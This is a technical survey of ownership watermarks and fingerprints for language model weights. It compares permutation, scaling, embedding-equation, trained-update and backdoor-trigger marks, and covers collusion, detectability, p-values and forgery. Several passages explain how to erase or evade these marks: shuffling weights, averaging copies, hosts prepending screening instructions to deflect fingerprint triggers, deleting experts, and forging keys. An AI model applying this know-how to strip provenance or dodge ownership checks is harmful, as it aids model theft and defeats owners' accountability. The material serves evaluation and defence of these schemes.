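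Guo and colleagues hide equations in the embeddings and state that their method withstands seven kinds of attack, including permutation, scaling and multiplication by invertible matrices. They say their experiments confirm this, but the experiments cover only fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and collusion. For the other three attacks, which change the weights but not the model's function, they rely on algebra.

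The algebra supports them on permutations and on matrices between queries and keys. For scaling, it depends on whether every coordinate has the same factor. Take the earlier example with the embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 1) and the weights W_Q = (1, 1) and W_K = (2, 1), which gave

M = [12, 21; 16, 28].

Suppose someone doubles the first normalization gain and halves the first entry of W_Q and W_K. The model's outputs stay the same, but the queries are now 2.5 and 2.5 and the keys are 3 and 4. The product becomes

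M′ = [7.5, 10; 7.5, 10],

which is not a multiple of M. The published detector leaves out the gains, so it would check the mark against the wrong quantity. If it multiplied the embeddings by the gains first, they would be (2, 2) and (6, 1), and the product would again be M. The repair is simple, but a test of the scaling attack would have shown that the detector needs it.

The table compares the two published readers after someone applies a rewriting throughout the model. In the middle column, experiments support the results for scaling, for matrices between queries and keys, and for both kinds of reordering. All other results in the table are derived from the algebra.

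| Rewriting | Order of weights (Luan and colleagues) | Equations in embeddings (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling of gains | Readable | Readable if all coordinates have the same factor |
| Matrices between queries and keys | Readable | Readable |
| Matrices between values and outputs | Head order unreadable without a different comparison | Readable |
| Random reordering of heads and neurons | Erased in every reordered slot | Readable |
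| Random reordering of shared coordinates | Erased in that slot | Readable |
| Rotation of the residual stream | Unreadable until Alice undoes it | Unreadable until Alice undoes it |

Each row of the embedding matrix belongs to a known token, so Alice can estimate a rotation by comparing the leaked rows with her own, and then reverse it. She would still lose the order of the shared coordinates, because a random rotation hides it completely, but she could read the other slots. Neither paper includes this step.

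Liu and colleagues include a similar step in their licensing scheme for mixture-of-experts models, which marks a copy with trained updates to the attention weights. Before reading the mark, the owner aligns the suspect model with the original, using products such as W_VW_O, in which inserted matrices cancel out. The owner then estimates how much of each possible update the suspect model contains. After common rewritings of the weights that preserve the model's function, the estimates were at least 0.996 for updates that were in the copy and at most 0.001 for those that weren't.

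Liu and colleagues avoid the central objection by storing the identifier in a small change to the model's function. Bob cannot reverse that change by rearranging the weights, however many times he does it, and Alice can undo his rearrangement before she looks for the mark.

An attacker who knows the method can still damage the values that carry the mark. If the mark is in the embeddings and he doesn't know which tokens are marked, he would have to disturb almost every row. The noise used to hide multi-user marks shows that a model can tolerate some disturbance of this kind, but Guo and colleagues don't test how much the mark can tolerate.

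### When recipients combine their copies

Each recipient can erase the mark alone, without reconstructing the rewritings Alice applied. Fernandez and colleagues argue, plausibly, that several recipients who compare equivalent copies would struggle to identify the rewritings, because the weights differ a great deal between copies and the recipients don't know in what order Alice applied them.

Without such shuffling, collusion achieves little against this kind of watermark. If recipients average copies whose neurons are in different orders, they ruin the model. If they line up the neurons first, the copies are the same apart from rounding, and the average keeps the order of the reference copy. If two recipients instead combine some layers from each copy, each identifier would match about half of the 64 chunks, and Alice could name both people.

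By contrast, averaging dilutes marks that change the function. Guo and colleagues simulated up to eight recipients averaging their weights, then tried each recipient's key on the result. For each key, they measured the share of marked rows that ranked in the lower half compared with random permutations. An unrelated key would give 50 percent. They report detecting up to eight colluders with the best settings for Llama 3 8B, but results varied with other settings.

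A rough calculation shows how fast this evidence weakens as the group of colluders grows. For a row marked in one colluder's copy, the secret key gives a result of zero in that copy and a result of ordinary size in the others, where the row is unmarked. Averaging c colluders' copies therefore leaves about (c − 1)/c of the ordinary result. If results follow a bell curve, the expected shares are as follows.

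| Colluders | Size of result compared with an unmarked row | Marked rows in the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 82% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 69% |
| 4 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 8 | 7/8 | 56% |

Suppose Alice has 1,000 recipients and 50 marked rows per copy. To keep the chance of accusing any innocent recipient at about 0.3 percent, she must require at least 41 of the 50 rows (82 percent) to rank in the lower half. Two colluders would be right at that threshold, and three would usually fall below it. Guo and colleagues seem to count a colluder as detectable as long as more than 50 percent of the rows rank in the lower half, but a share just above 50 percent is far too little evidence for an accusation.

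Liu and colleagues designed their identifiers to trace groups of colluders, using a randomized code called a Tardos code. For each position in the identifier, the owner draws a random probability for every symbol and uses these probabilities to choose each recipient's symbol. If three colluders have the symbols 2, 2 and 0 at one position, their averaged model contains two-thirds of the update for 2 and one-third of the update for 0. The owner measures these fractions at every position and looks for the group of recipients whose symbols fit them.

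The table gives the largest group of colluders for which the owner correctly named at least one member in every trial. The results were the same for all five models.

| Symbols to choose from | Positions | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 32 | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 16 | 12 | 100 | 64 | 20 |

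The default uses four symbols and 16 positions, which requires 64 trained updates. It can trace groups of five among 10,000 recipients. Larger populations are harder because more groups would leave the same fractions, and the owner then declines to name anyone. A longer identifier or more symbols helps but requires more training. The figure of 100 among 100 recipients means less because that group includes everyone, so any name would be correct.

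These tests require access to the weights, and the colluders only average their copies. Guo and colleagues mention other ways to combine copies, such as taking the median or maximum of each weight or joining parts of different copies, but neither team tested them.

### Attacks on trained responses

Rearranging the weights doesn't affect a backdoor watermark, but a thief who sells access to the model controls its inputs and outputs. Without changing the weights, the thief can refuse prompts that look unusual or withhold answers to which another model assigns a very low probability.

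In September 2025, Nasery and colleagues studied malicious hosts of this kind. Their attacks bypassed the ownership checks of all ten recent fingerprinting schemes they targeted, while keeping the models highly useful to ordinary users. So although 77 percent of Perinucleus triggers survived fine-tuning, that result is a poor guide to what happens when the host expects a test.

Filters at the interface protect the thief only while Alice has to use that interface. If a court gives her the weights, she can run the model herself and send it the triggers directly. To stop the triggers from working then, the thief has to change the model itself. Liu and colleagues tested several such changes on their own mark, in which a trigger changes which experts the model uses.

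One attack adds random noise to the router's scores. Moderate noise had little effect on the mark. At the highest noise level, the owner correctly read only 28.1 percent of the symbols for OLMoE, 42.2 percent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 26.6 percent for Moonlight. Guessing among the four possible symbols would give 25 percent. Liu and colleagues point out that this much noise badly damages the models. Perplexity rose more than a thousandfold for OLMoE and about sixteenfold for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For Moonlight, however, it rose by only 52 percent, a serious loss of quality that some thieves might still accept.

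An attacker who knows that the scheme relies on rarely used experts can delete them. Removing the least-used quarter in the marked layers changed perplexity by at most 2.1 percent and reduced the share of correct symbols to between 69 and 77 percent. The owner could still identify at least 90 percent of copies among 10,000 recipients. Removing half the experts lowered this to between 12 and 73 percent, depending on the model. When the owner read the updates from the attention weights instead, every identification was correct, because deleting experts doesn't change those weights.

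Liu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the method, guesses the triggers at random and trains the router away from the marked experts. The owner could still read every symbol. But this attacker trained on only 600 examples, and the guessed triggers were presumably wrong. An attacker who discovered the real triggers could target the training much better.

### What each kind of mark loses

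The marks differ in what an attacker needs to defeat them and in what evidence Alice has left.

| Mark | What a knowledgeable attacker needs | What Alice loses | What she can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of weights | The weights and a few seconds of computing | The identifier, completely | A match with her original model |
| Equations in embeddings | Several copies to average, or enough noise | Confidence in each recipient's key | The query-key product |
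| Trained updates in attention weights | A large enough group of colluders, or a costly change to the model | Some or all of the identifier | A match with her original model |
| Backdoor | Control of the prompts and answers | Evidence from queries | The triggers, if she gets the weights |

An equivalent-copy watermark takes the least effort to insert and to remove. A random reordering leaves no trace of the recipient, however large the code. By contrast, when a group averages trained marks, traces of every member remain, and a larger code can make them easier to read.

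Alice can put more than one kind of mark in a copy. Yan and colleagues note that several earlier schemes combine black-box and white-box marks, so that the owner can gather evidence through queries and then confirm it once a court grants access to the weights. Bob would have to deal with both marks, because reordering the neurons doesn't affect a trained response and filtering prompts doesn't change the order of the neurons. If he knew about only one mark, the other could still identify him.

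## Whether the marks can be noticed

A recipient can look for a watermark in the model's answers, in the numbers in his own file, or in the differences between his file and someone else's. An equivalent-copy watermark barely affects the answers, and the order of the neurons in a single file doesn't reveal it. But two recipients who compare files will see immediately that they have different versions.

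### Why equivalent copies can give different answers

Equivalent copies match exactly only in exact arithmetic. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds it back to 256. The order of addition therefore matters:

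(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but (1 + 1) + 256 = 258.

Reordering a layer's neurons changes the order in which the layer adds their contributions, so rounding can make the total slightly different. Chips usually add at higher precision and round only the result, which makes the differences much smaller, but these differences pass through dozens of layers.

These differences change the predicted token only if the two best candidates are nearly tied. Near-ties are common at this precision. In bfloat16, for example, token scores between 16 and 32 must be multiples of 0.125, so two tokens can easily get the same score.

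Unlike reordering, which only moves the stored numbers, scaling introduces another error because it replaces each number with a new one that must be rounded to fit the file's format. Alice could avoid this by scaling only by powers of two, which change a number's exponent but not its digits. Seven powers of two lie between 0.1 and 10, the range that Fernandez and colleagues used, which is more than enough choice with thousands of coordinates to scale.

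### How much the answers change

To measure distortion, Fernandez and colleagues gave the marked and original LLaMA 7B the same 1,000 passages of 256 tokens and compared their most likely next tokens. Permutations changed 0.20 percent of these predictions, query-key rotations 0.18 percent and scalings 0.24 percent. All three together changed 1.77 percent, nearly three times the sum of the separate figures. Distortion also grew with text length, and with scalings it reached 2.5 percent at the last token of 1,024-token passages.

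When Luan and colleagues applied the same three rewritings together to Llama 2 7B, only 0.17 percent of predictions changed, no more than with scaling alone. The larger combined effect in the original test may therefore have come from that test's model or software. Their own scheme, which uses only permutations, gave the following results.

| Model | Predictions changed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
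|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.45% | 9.194 | 9.195 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.15% | 7.449 | 7.449 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.13% | 9.937 | 9.937 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.17% | 6.151 | 6.151 |
| Gemma 7B | 7.68% | 8.934 | 8.935 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.09% | 13.102 | 13.102 |

Llama 2's distortion is low, at one ninth of Llama 3.1's, probably because of its number format. Its standard download uses float16, which keeps three more binary digits than the bfloat16 used by the newer models and so rounds eight times more finely.

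The new rewriting changed 7.68 percent of Gemma's predictions, almost the same share as the older ones, which changed 7.67 percent for permutations and 7.92 percent for query-key matrices. This suggests that the figure depends more on how often Gemma's top candidates are nearly tied than on the type of mark. Near-ties would also explain why perplexity hardly changed. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.301 and 0.300, a tiny change can swap their order, but the probability of the correct token stays almost the same.

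Wood and Stringer compared reordering with quantization, which many users accept as harmless. They ran 500 Wikipedia sentences through each model and recorded how often the most likely token stayed the same. They also measured the divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which is zero if they are identical. The table gives the worst of five random reorderings for each model, with divergence in thousandths.

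| Change to the model | TinyLlama: same top token | TinyLlama: divergence | Mistral 7B: same top token | Mistral 7B: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 98.69% | 0.58 | 98.61% | 1.94 |
| 8-bit quantization (Q8_0) | 97.60% | 2.09 | 98.43% | 1.03 |
| 8-bit quantization (LLM.int8) | 93.22% | 16.35 | 94.93% | 9.44 |
| 6-bit quantization (Q6_K) | 94.60% | 21.34 | 95.11% | 102.81 |

Reordering changed TinyLlama less than any quantization method did, by every measure. On Mistral, reordering kept the top token slightly more often than the mildest quantization method did, but its divergence was nearly twice as high. Averaged over the five reorderings, agreement on the top token was 98.67 percent for Mistral and 97.06 percent for GPT-OSS 20B, the mixture-of-experts model.

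When the TinyLlama test was repeated at 32-bit precision, the top token matched at essentially every position and the divergence was about eight million times smaller, so rounding had caused nearly all of the difference. Higher precision would not fully undo the effect of scaling, because the scaled weights in the 16-bit file are already rounded.

The embedding mark from Guo and colleagues changes the function the model computes, but their benchmarks are too coarse to show by how much. The average score of every marked version of Llama 3 8B stayed within half a point of the unmarked model's. The largest drop on any task was 3.6 points, on CB. All the CB scores are multiples of 1/56, so the test apparently had 56 questions and the marked model answered two fewer correctly.

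Bob can't measure any of these changes without the original model. Wood and Stringer suggest, but did not try, a test that might not need it. They expect a model to perform best in its original order, so a copy that performs no better than a random reordering of itself could be marked. Bob could shuffle his copy many times and see whether the order he received performs unusually well. The original order's advantage would be very hard to measure, since reordering changed perplexity by at most 0.001 in the table above. It might also disappear on a different chip, because hardware and software affect the order of addition too.

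### What a single copy gives away

Suppose Bob's file has three neurons in the order C, A, B. He can't tell from them that Alice's original order was A, B, C. A model's starting weights are usually drawn at random in the same way for every neuron, and training doesn't favor any position. The finished model's order is therefore already random, and shuffling it leaves every order as likely as before.

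In steganography, the study of hidden messages, a method is perfectly secure if files with and without a message follow the same probability distribution. Wood and Stringer apply this definition to reordered weights. They know of no natural bias toward particular orders in a trained network, so they assume that an unmarked model is equally likely to have any order. That assumption would fail for a network trained so that its first few neurons also work as a smaller model.

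The message format can leave a trace because the program reads the message by comparing the weights with a standard order instead of the original. Three neurons have six possible orders, numbered 0 to 5, but two bits can only select numbers 0 to 3. Anyone who knows the standard order can therefore tell that a model with order 4 or 5 carries no message in this format. Having order 0 to 3 doesn't prove that a model is marked, since two-thirds of unmarked models would have one of these orders, but a cautious user could reject all such models. Defining the standard order with a secret key removes this clue.

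Alice's equivalent copies don't have this problem as long as her original weights are private, because the new order of the neurons reveals a mark only when compared with the original order. The protection fails if she built her model by fine-tuning a public one without reordering it first. Fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons, so Bob could match the neurons in his copy to those in the public model and recover the original order.

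Scaling is easier to notice. Fernandez and colleagues spread their factors α evenly on a logarithmic scale, so in about a quarter of coordinate pairs, the two factors differ more than tenfold. The table shows an invented example with four coordinates, where the row length is the length of the matching row in the next weight matrix.

| Gain before | Row length before | α | Gain after | Row length after |
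|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 8 | 4.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

Scaling raised the ratio of the largest gain to the smallest from 1.5 to 48. Larger gains now also go with shorter rows. In a real model, the same pattern would appear in every matrix that takes the normalized vector as input. Bob could spot it by comparing his file with any unscaled model of similar design, but he would learn only that somebody had scaled the weights, not what the message was.

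Fernandez and colleagues call their marks stealthy because the outputs don't change, but the marks might still be noticeable in the weights. They don't report a test for statistical traces. Alice could choose factors closer to 1, such as 0.9 to 1.1, but she would find the marks harder to read after someone modified the copy.

Query-key rotations may also leave a trace. Common optimizers such as Adam adjust each coordinate separately, so training can concentrate large weights in particular coordinates. Rotation spreads those weights over a pair of coordinates, whereas reordering only moves them. It is an open question whether this difference is noticeable in practice.

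An outsider could notice the embedding mark if Alice chose a poor scaling factor, since every marked row would have ten entries that are all too large or all too small. If their sizes match the other entries, an outsider has little evidence of the mark, because the ten solved values are scattered among the 4,096 in a row of Llama 3 8B.

### What two copies give away

Two recipients of equivalent copies can match the neurons in one file with those in the other, using the same assignment method that Alice uses to read the mark. If the first file has the order C, A, B and the second has B, C, A, they learn how to turn one into the other. They then know that Alice marked their copies, but not what her original order was. If she chose each copy's order independently and uniformly from all possible orders, every original order remains equally likely, however many copies they compare.

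Luan and colleagues allow only derangements, in which no item keeps its original place, instead of choosing uniformly from all orders. For short lists, this rule itself leaks information, because every copy shows one place where a given item did not start. The groups of three query heads in Llama 3.2 3B are the worst case. If a group's original order is A, B, C, every copy has either B, C, A or C, A, B. Two recipients who compare different versions see A in third place in one and second place in the other, so they know it started in first. They can work out the original places of B and C in the same way.

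Two copies should differ this way in about half of their groups. The leak is limited because recovering the order of 8,192 neurons like this would take thousands of copies. Still, ordinary random permutations would be safer for the query heads within a group.

Subtracting one recipient's copy from another's is much more revealing for an embedding mark, so multi-user mode adds noise to the unmarked rows. Without that noise, two copies of Llama 3 8B with 50 marked tokens each would differ in at most 100 of 128,256 embedding rows, and the recipients could damage those rows without changing the rest.

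To hide the marked rows, the noise has to change ordinary rows by about as much as the mark changes the marked ones. Otherwise, recipients could measure the difference between the two versions of each row and look for the 100 rows where it is unusual. Guo and colleagues say they evaluate how hard it is to find the marked positions, but their collusion experiment only tests whether the mark is still readable after several copies are averaged.

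### Triggers and answers that stand out

A backdoor watermark can be noticed in the prompts, because Alice has to send the trigger to whoever runs the model. *ImF* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a host could screen for triggers. Its attack puts two instructions before every prompt. They tell the model to check the prompt for signs of a fingerprint and give a stock reply if it finds any. Otherwise, the model has to reason step by step toward an answer that fits the question. The host doesn't change the weights or train anything.

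The researchers tried this on 15 models of up to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of backdoor. Instructional Fingerprinting uses garbled triggers. Chain & Hash pairs ordinary questions with short, unrelated answers, such as "OK", that a hash function chooses. The researchers designed the third, ImF, so that both the question and the answer look natural. The table gives the average share of each model's ten triggers that still produced the secret answer.

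| Backdoor | Full fine-tuning, no screening | Full fine-tuning, screening | LoRA, no screening | LoRA, screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 0% | 82% | 0% |
| Chain & Hash | 99% | 99% | 57% | 25% |
| ImF | 100% | 100% | 91% | 76% |

Screening stopped every garbled trigger. These triggers are easy to detect, since the published example includes the hint "this is a FINGERPRINT message". Without that label, some might have passed, although a reviewer would probably still notice the mix of scripts and symbols.

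The results for Chain & Hash are better than Wu and colleagues suggest. When full fine-tuning inserted the mark, screening had no effect on 14 of the 15 models, even though the answers didn't fit the questions. The models had learned those answers too firmly for an added instruction to change them. Chain & Hash did worse when someone fine-tuned the marked model before screening, averaging 55 percent compared with 90 percent for ImF. The paper doesn't report how often the screening blocked ordinary prompts, which a host with paying customers would need to know.

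People can also notice a backdoor watermark if the model gives its strange response without the trigger. Wu and colleagues examined published models marked with Instructional Fingerprinting and found that about 3 percent of ordinary queries produced the secret answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog. At that rate, someone who sent 100 ordinary prompts would have a 95 percent chance of seeing the word at least once, and the repetition would be obvious after a few hundred. The method's 2024 paper had reported no effect on normal behavior.

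Replacing most of the garbled text also did not prevent the response. In one example, a few arbitrary characters were enough to trigger it, although the test prompt kept the "FINGERPRINT" hint. Wu and colleagues cite a leakage rate of 0 to 10 percent for Chain & Hash, taken from its original paper.

Someone with the weights can search for triggers privately, with no limit on queries. Guessing at random is impractical, because Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows more than 10⁸¹ prompts of 16 tokens. But once the model has given the secret answer by mistake, the searcher can use its gradients to look for prompts that make that answer more likely. This is harder if every trigger has its own plausible answer, because no single response keeps recurring. Wu and colleagues argue that defenses against malicious backdoors may not work on fingerprints that resemble natural questions, but they did not test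 this with any method that reconstructs triggers from a model's weights.

### Triggers that look ordinary

ImF starts with the answer and hides the owner's message in the answer's wording. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and ImF divides the tokens into groups with roughly equal total probability. The next bits of the message determine the group, and ImF picks a token from it at random, in proportion to the token's probability.

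Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25. The program can put the first two in one group and the last two in another, so each group totals 0.50. A message bit of 0 selects the first group, and a 1 selects the second. If the message bits are random, each token still appears as often as it would in ordinary text, so the answer reads naturally. When one token has a probability above 0.5, the program can't balance the groups, so it hides nothing at that step.

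Another model then writes a question that fits the answer. In the published example, the prompt is a four-step request for a summary of scientific journal discussions. The steps specify the years, the topics, anonymity and a length of about ten words. The secret answer is a one-line summary of those points. When Wu and colleagues removed some of the steps or left one blank, the model gave an ordinary reply instead.

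The question must not lead an unmarked model to the same answer, so the program tests it on the model before marking and revises it if the reply is too similar to that answer. The published pseudocode reverses this test and stops when the two answers are similar. The detailed steps matter most when LoRA inserts the mark. On average, 76 percent of the secret answers passed screening with these steps, but only 32 percent passed without them.

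Natural triggers also have drawbacks. A person has to check the pairs at the end of each revision cycle, which is manageable for ten triggers but not for the thousands that Nasery and colleagues inserted with an automatic method. When LoRA inserted the mark, the share of secret answers under screening ranged from 20 to 100 percent across models.

The black-box check in *SEAL* avoids unusual answers. The paper argues that backdoors are easy to lose because they are exceptions to the model's normal behavior, so it attaches its mark to facts the model already knows. A host would see only questions about subjects such as Paris, which the model would still answer correctly. The mark is in small shifts in the scores of other tokens, and the host could hide those scores by returning only text.

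### No shared test for both kinds of mark

None of these studies ran the same detector on weight marks and backdoors to see which is easier to notice. *SEAL* comes closest, because it compares white-box lineage tests with two backdoor methods on the same six base models. It measures how well an owner can recognize a model's descendants, and the backdoors did little better than chance, far worse than HuRef. It does not measure how well a recipient can notice a mark. *SEAL* also lists the method by Guo and colleagues in a table of features but does not test it.

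In a fair comparison, an examiner would get one marked and one unmarked copy of the same model, with full access to the weights and unlimited queries, and the score would be how often the examiner picks the marked one. If the mark were a random order of neurons and the examiner didn't know the original order, the examiner could do no better than chance from the weights. With Instructional Fingerprinting, a few hundred ordinary prompts should be enough to identify the marked copy.

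## What a detected mark proves, and to whom

The identifier Alice reads from a leaked copy may partly match the one she gave Bob. Before she accuses him, she needs to know how often an innocent recipient's identifier would match equally well. If he denies the leak, she also has to convince an outsider who has no reason to trust her account of the original model.

### The chance of a false match

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. Fernandez and colleagues calculate it from the number of matching chunks. With 64 one-byte chunks, each byte of an innocent recipient's identifier has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the byte Alice extracted. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight of the 64 positions, and for each choice the probability that all eight match is 1/256⁸. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is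 slightly too high because it counts some outcomes more than once. The exact probability of eight or more matches is 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰.

More recipients mean more opportunities for a false match. If p is the probability for one recipient, the probability of at least one false match among N recipients is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is close to Np when Np is small. For 100 recipients, this is about 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. With a million recipients it would be about 1 in 5,000, so Alice should require more than eight matches. Requiring ten brings it down to one in ten million.

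The formula assumes that chunks match independently. Alice can ensure this by drawing every identifier uniformly at random, because an innocent recipient's bytes are then independent of the leaked file's contents. The p-value therefore depends on her random number generator, not on how neural networks behave. If she assigns consecutive numbers instead, two customers' identifiers may differ in only one byte, and the formula no longer applies.

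For the mark in the embeddings, Guo and colleagues count rows instead of bytes. Since an innocent recipient's key has a 0.2 chance of ranking low enough on each of the 50 rows, the probability that it does so on at least 30 is the sum of

C(50, j) · 0.2^j · 0.8^(50−j)

for j from 30 to 50, where C(50, j) is the number of ways to choose j rows. The table shows how much depends on the number of rows Alice requires.

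| Rows required | One innocent recipient | Any of 100,000 innocent recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 19% |
| 28 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.2% |
| 30 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.007% |

This calculation also assumes that the rows are independent. Although they share the matrix A, the random keys support that assumption for false matches, because Alice draws a separate permutation for each row and compares it with other random permutations of the same row. If the suspect file has nothing to do with a recipient's key, the key's permutation is equally likely to have any rank, whatever A is. A test on unmarked models could still reveal programming mistakes, such as using the same random numbers for every row.

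The figure of 0.007 percent is for a single suspect model. If Alice scanned 10,000 unrelated public models with all 100,000 keys, she should expect about 0.7 false matches. She can avoid most of these by first checking that a suspect model descends from hers.

### From a copy to a person

In the harshest noise test of equivalent copies, Fernandez and colleagues read about half the bytes correctly and report p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰. At that level, a mistake in Alice's records is far more likely than a chance match to make her accuse the wrong customer.

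A match identifies a copy, but not the person who leaked it. A hacker may have stolen Bob's copy, or one of his employees may have posted it. Alice's own staff could also have leaked it, because anyone with the original weights and the list of identifiers can recreate Bob's copy in seconds. Within the company, Alice can use a match to decide where to start asking questions. In a dispute, she would also need delivery records and evidence of who had access to the file on both sides.

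### What an examiner needs to see

The kind of mark determines what Alice has to hand over to an outside examiner.

| Mark | What the examiner needs from the suspect | What Alice must provide | What disclosure costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of weights | The weights | The original weights, the code for the orders and the list of identifiers | The confidentiality of her model |
| Equations in embeddings | The weights | The original embeddings and the recipient's key | That key, and part of her model |
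| Backdoor | Answers to prompts | The triggers and their responses | Every trigger she reveals |

A backdoor needs the least access. Alice can limit the damage from disclosure by revealing only some of her triggers. Revealing one recipient's embedding key mainly exposes the 50 rows marked in that recipient's copy, so she can keep using the other keys.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, describe an arrangement in which a trusted examiner gets temporary access to the weights of both models. They argue that legally admissible proof of derivation requires this access. The arrangement protects Alice's model from Bob and the public, but the examiner also needs to know that her "original" is genuine.

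### An original made up after the fact

The order of the weights identifies a recipient only relative to an original order. Suppose the leaked file has three neurons in the order C, A, B. Bob's mark moves the last neuron to the front, and Carol's swaps the first two. If the original order was A, B, C, the file is Bob's copy. If Alice claims that the original order was A, C, B, the same file appears to be Carol's copy.

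A dishonest owner can do this with a full model by taking the leaked file, undoing the orders that belong to whichever customer she wants to blame, and presenting the result as her original. This file is equivalent to the real original, so it works just as well. The p-value is no protection here, because it is valid only if nobody chose the original to produce a match. In the trials that Luan and colleagues call forgery, they only shuffled the weights of a marked copy, so the trials don't cover this case either.

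A court could require Alice to commit to her evidence before sending out any copies. She could do this by depositing a cryptographic hash of the original weights, the code for the orders and the list of identifiers with a third party. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. The examiner would later check that what Alice submits matches the deposit.

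If she made no deposit, copies held by other customers could help the examiner check whether the original is genuine. If it is, each copy should decode to its customer's identifier on Alice's list. If the original was made up from the leaked file, the copies would decode to nonsense, because their orders would no longer differ from it in the registered ways. The customers would have to agree to show the examiner their files, and the files would have to be unaltered.

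### Rival claims of ownership

A thief may also claim to have created the model. Guo and colleagues consider a thief who adds a second mark to the stolen copy, and one who works backward from the copy to a supposed original without the second mark. Both the newly marked copy and the supposed original would still contain the first owner's mark. An outsider can tell who came first because the true owner can produce an unmarked model and one with only her own mark, while the thief can't produce an unmarked model or one with only the thief's mark.

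That argument depends on the thief being unable to remove the owner's mark. With an equivalent-copy watermark, he can remove it by shuffling the weights, then call the result his original. Each side then has a file without the other's mark, so the outsider can't settle the dispute from the marks and has to rely on dated deposits or training records.

The argument also assumes that nobody can make up a key for a model that was never marked with it. The published check doesn't prevent this. A thief can choose any 50 rows and try random permutations of each one until it ranks in the lowest 20 percent, which takes five tries per row on average. About 250 tries would produce a key that passes on all 50 rows without changing the model. The key would probably also pass on the true owner's unmarked original, because the original differs from a single-user copy in only a few hundred embedding values.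 The thief could then claim that the owner's original carries his mark.

Adi and colleagues ruled out this kind of false claim with their condition of non-trivial ownership, but it is also possible with other weight marks. In the 2017 scheme by Uchida and colleagues, for example, the weights (3, 1, −2) give a sum of 3 with the key (1, 0, 0), which makes the bit 1, and a sum of −3 with the key (−1, 0, 0), which makes it 0. A forger can produce any message by choosing a key that fits it.

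*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) closes this gap by requiring the message to be the hash of the key. If a forger adjusts the key to get the right bits, the message it has to produce changes unpredictably. The check also uses the hash to choose which weights carry the mark. It repeats the message along the list of weights, keeps the weights that line up with a 1, and discards the others, then does the same to the remaining weights several times. If the owner's message is 1010 and a rival's is 0110, each selects eight of 16 weights in the first round, with four in common, and four in the second, with none in common.

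The check requires at least 226 of 256 bits (88.28 percent) to match. If the hash behaves like a random function, a forged key passes with a probability below 2⁻¹²⁸. On ResNet-18, a small image classifier, forgers who could choose the key freely reached a perfect match with the 2017 scheme and one newer scheme. Against the hashed mark, ten random forgeries matched about 49 percent of the bits on average, as expected from guessing. The hash function is much stronger support for the mark's security than these ten trials.

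Yao and colleagues also tested whether a rival could overwrite the owner's mark. They embedded the rival's mark 1,000 times as strongly as the original while retraining the network on a different set of images. The owner could still read every bit of the hashed mark but only 53.9 percent of the bits in the 2017 scheme. None of their four types of attack reordered neurons. Because the hash selects weights by position, the owner would have to restore the original order before checking a shuffled model.

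Using a hash to derive every row and permutation from a short seed would only partly protect Guo and colleagues' scheme. A thief could no longer choose the rows and permutations one by one, but he could still try about 1.4 billion seeds until one passed on 30 rows, which is feasible for a computer. Passing on 30 rows may therefore rule out coincidence without ruling out a deliberate search. Requiring 40 rows would raise the number of seeds to nearly 8 billion billion, but some fine-tuned copies that carry the mark would then fail the check.

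For an equivalent-copy watermark, hashing the key doesn't stop a dishonest owner from forging a match. She can pick a key, compute its hash, derive the orders from the hash, and undo them in the leaked file to make a matching original. To prevent this, an owner has to commit to the original itself.

### Inputs chosen to create a match

An accuser can also manipulate a lineage test. HuRef, the test by Zeng and colleagues, compares products of weights and token embeddings, so its result depends on the choice of tokens. Zhang, Xu and Zheng used this to make two unrelated models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B, look related without changing either model. They started with random lists of tokens and kept those that gave the most similar results for the two models. They then combined these lists, changed some tokens at random and repeated the process. After 100 rounds, the similarity had risen from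 28 to 95 percent, and the dog pictures that HuRef generates for the two models looked alike.

The attack works only if the accuser chooses the tokens. An examiner who independently applied Zeng and colleagues' rule for selecting rare tokens would not use the manipulated list. The 95 percent figure is also for the compressed version that HuRef uses to draw its pictures, not the full products.

Another test, REEF, compares how two models represent the same texts internally. The similarity between Llama 2 7B and seven unrelated models ranged from 0.19 to 0.24 on one set of questions and from 0.59 to 0.68 on a set of movie reviews. An accuser could make unrelated models look related by choosing the reviews. The texts therefore have to be fixed before anyone sees the results, as with triggers and keys.

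### Testing whether two models are related

If Bob has erased the identifier, Alice can still show that the leaked model descends from hers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest statistical basis for this, a test of whether two models started from independent random weights. If they were independent, the order of the neurons in one model is unrelated to the order in the other, so shuffling one model's neurons shouldn't make the pair systematically less similar.

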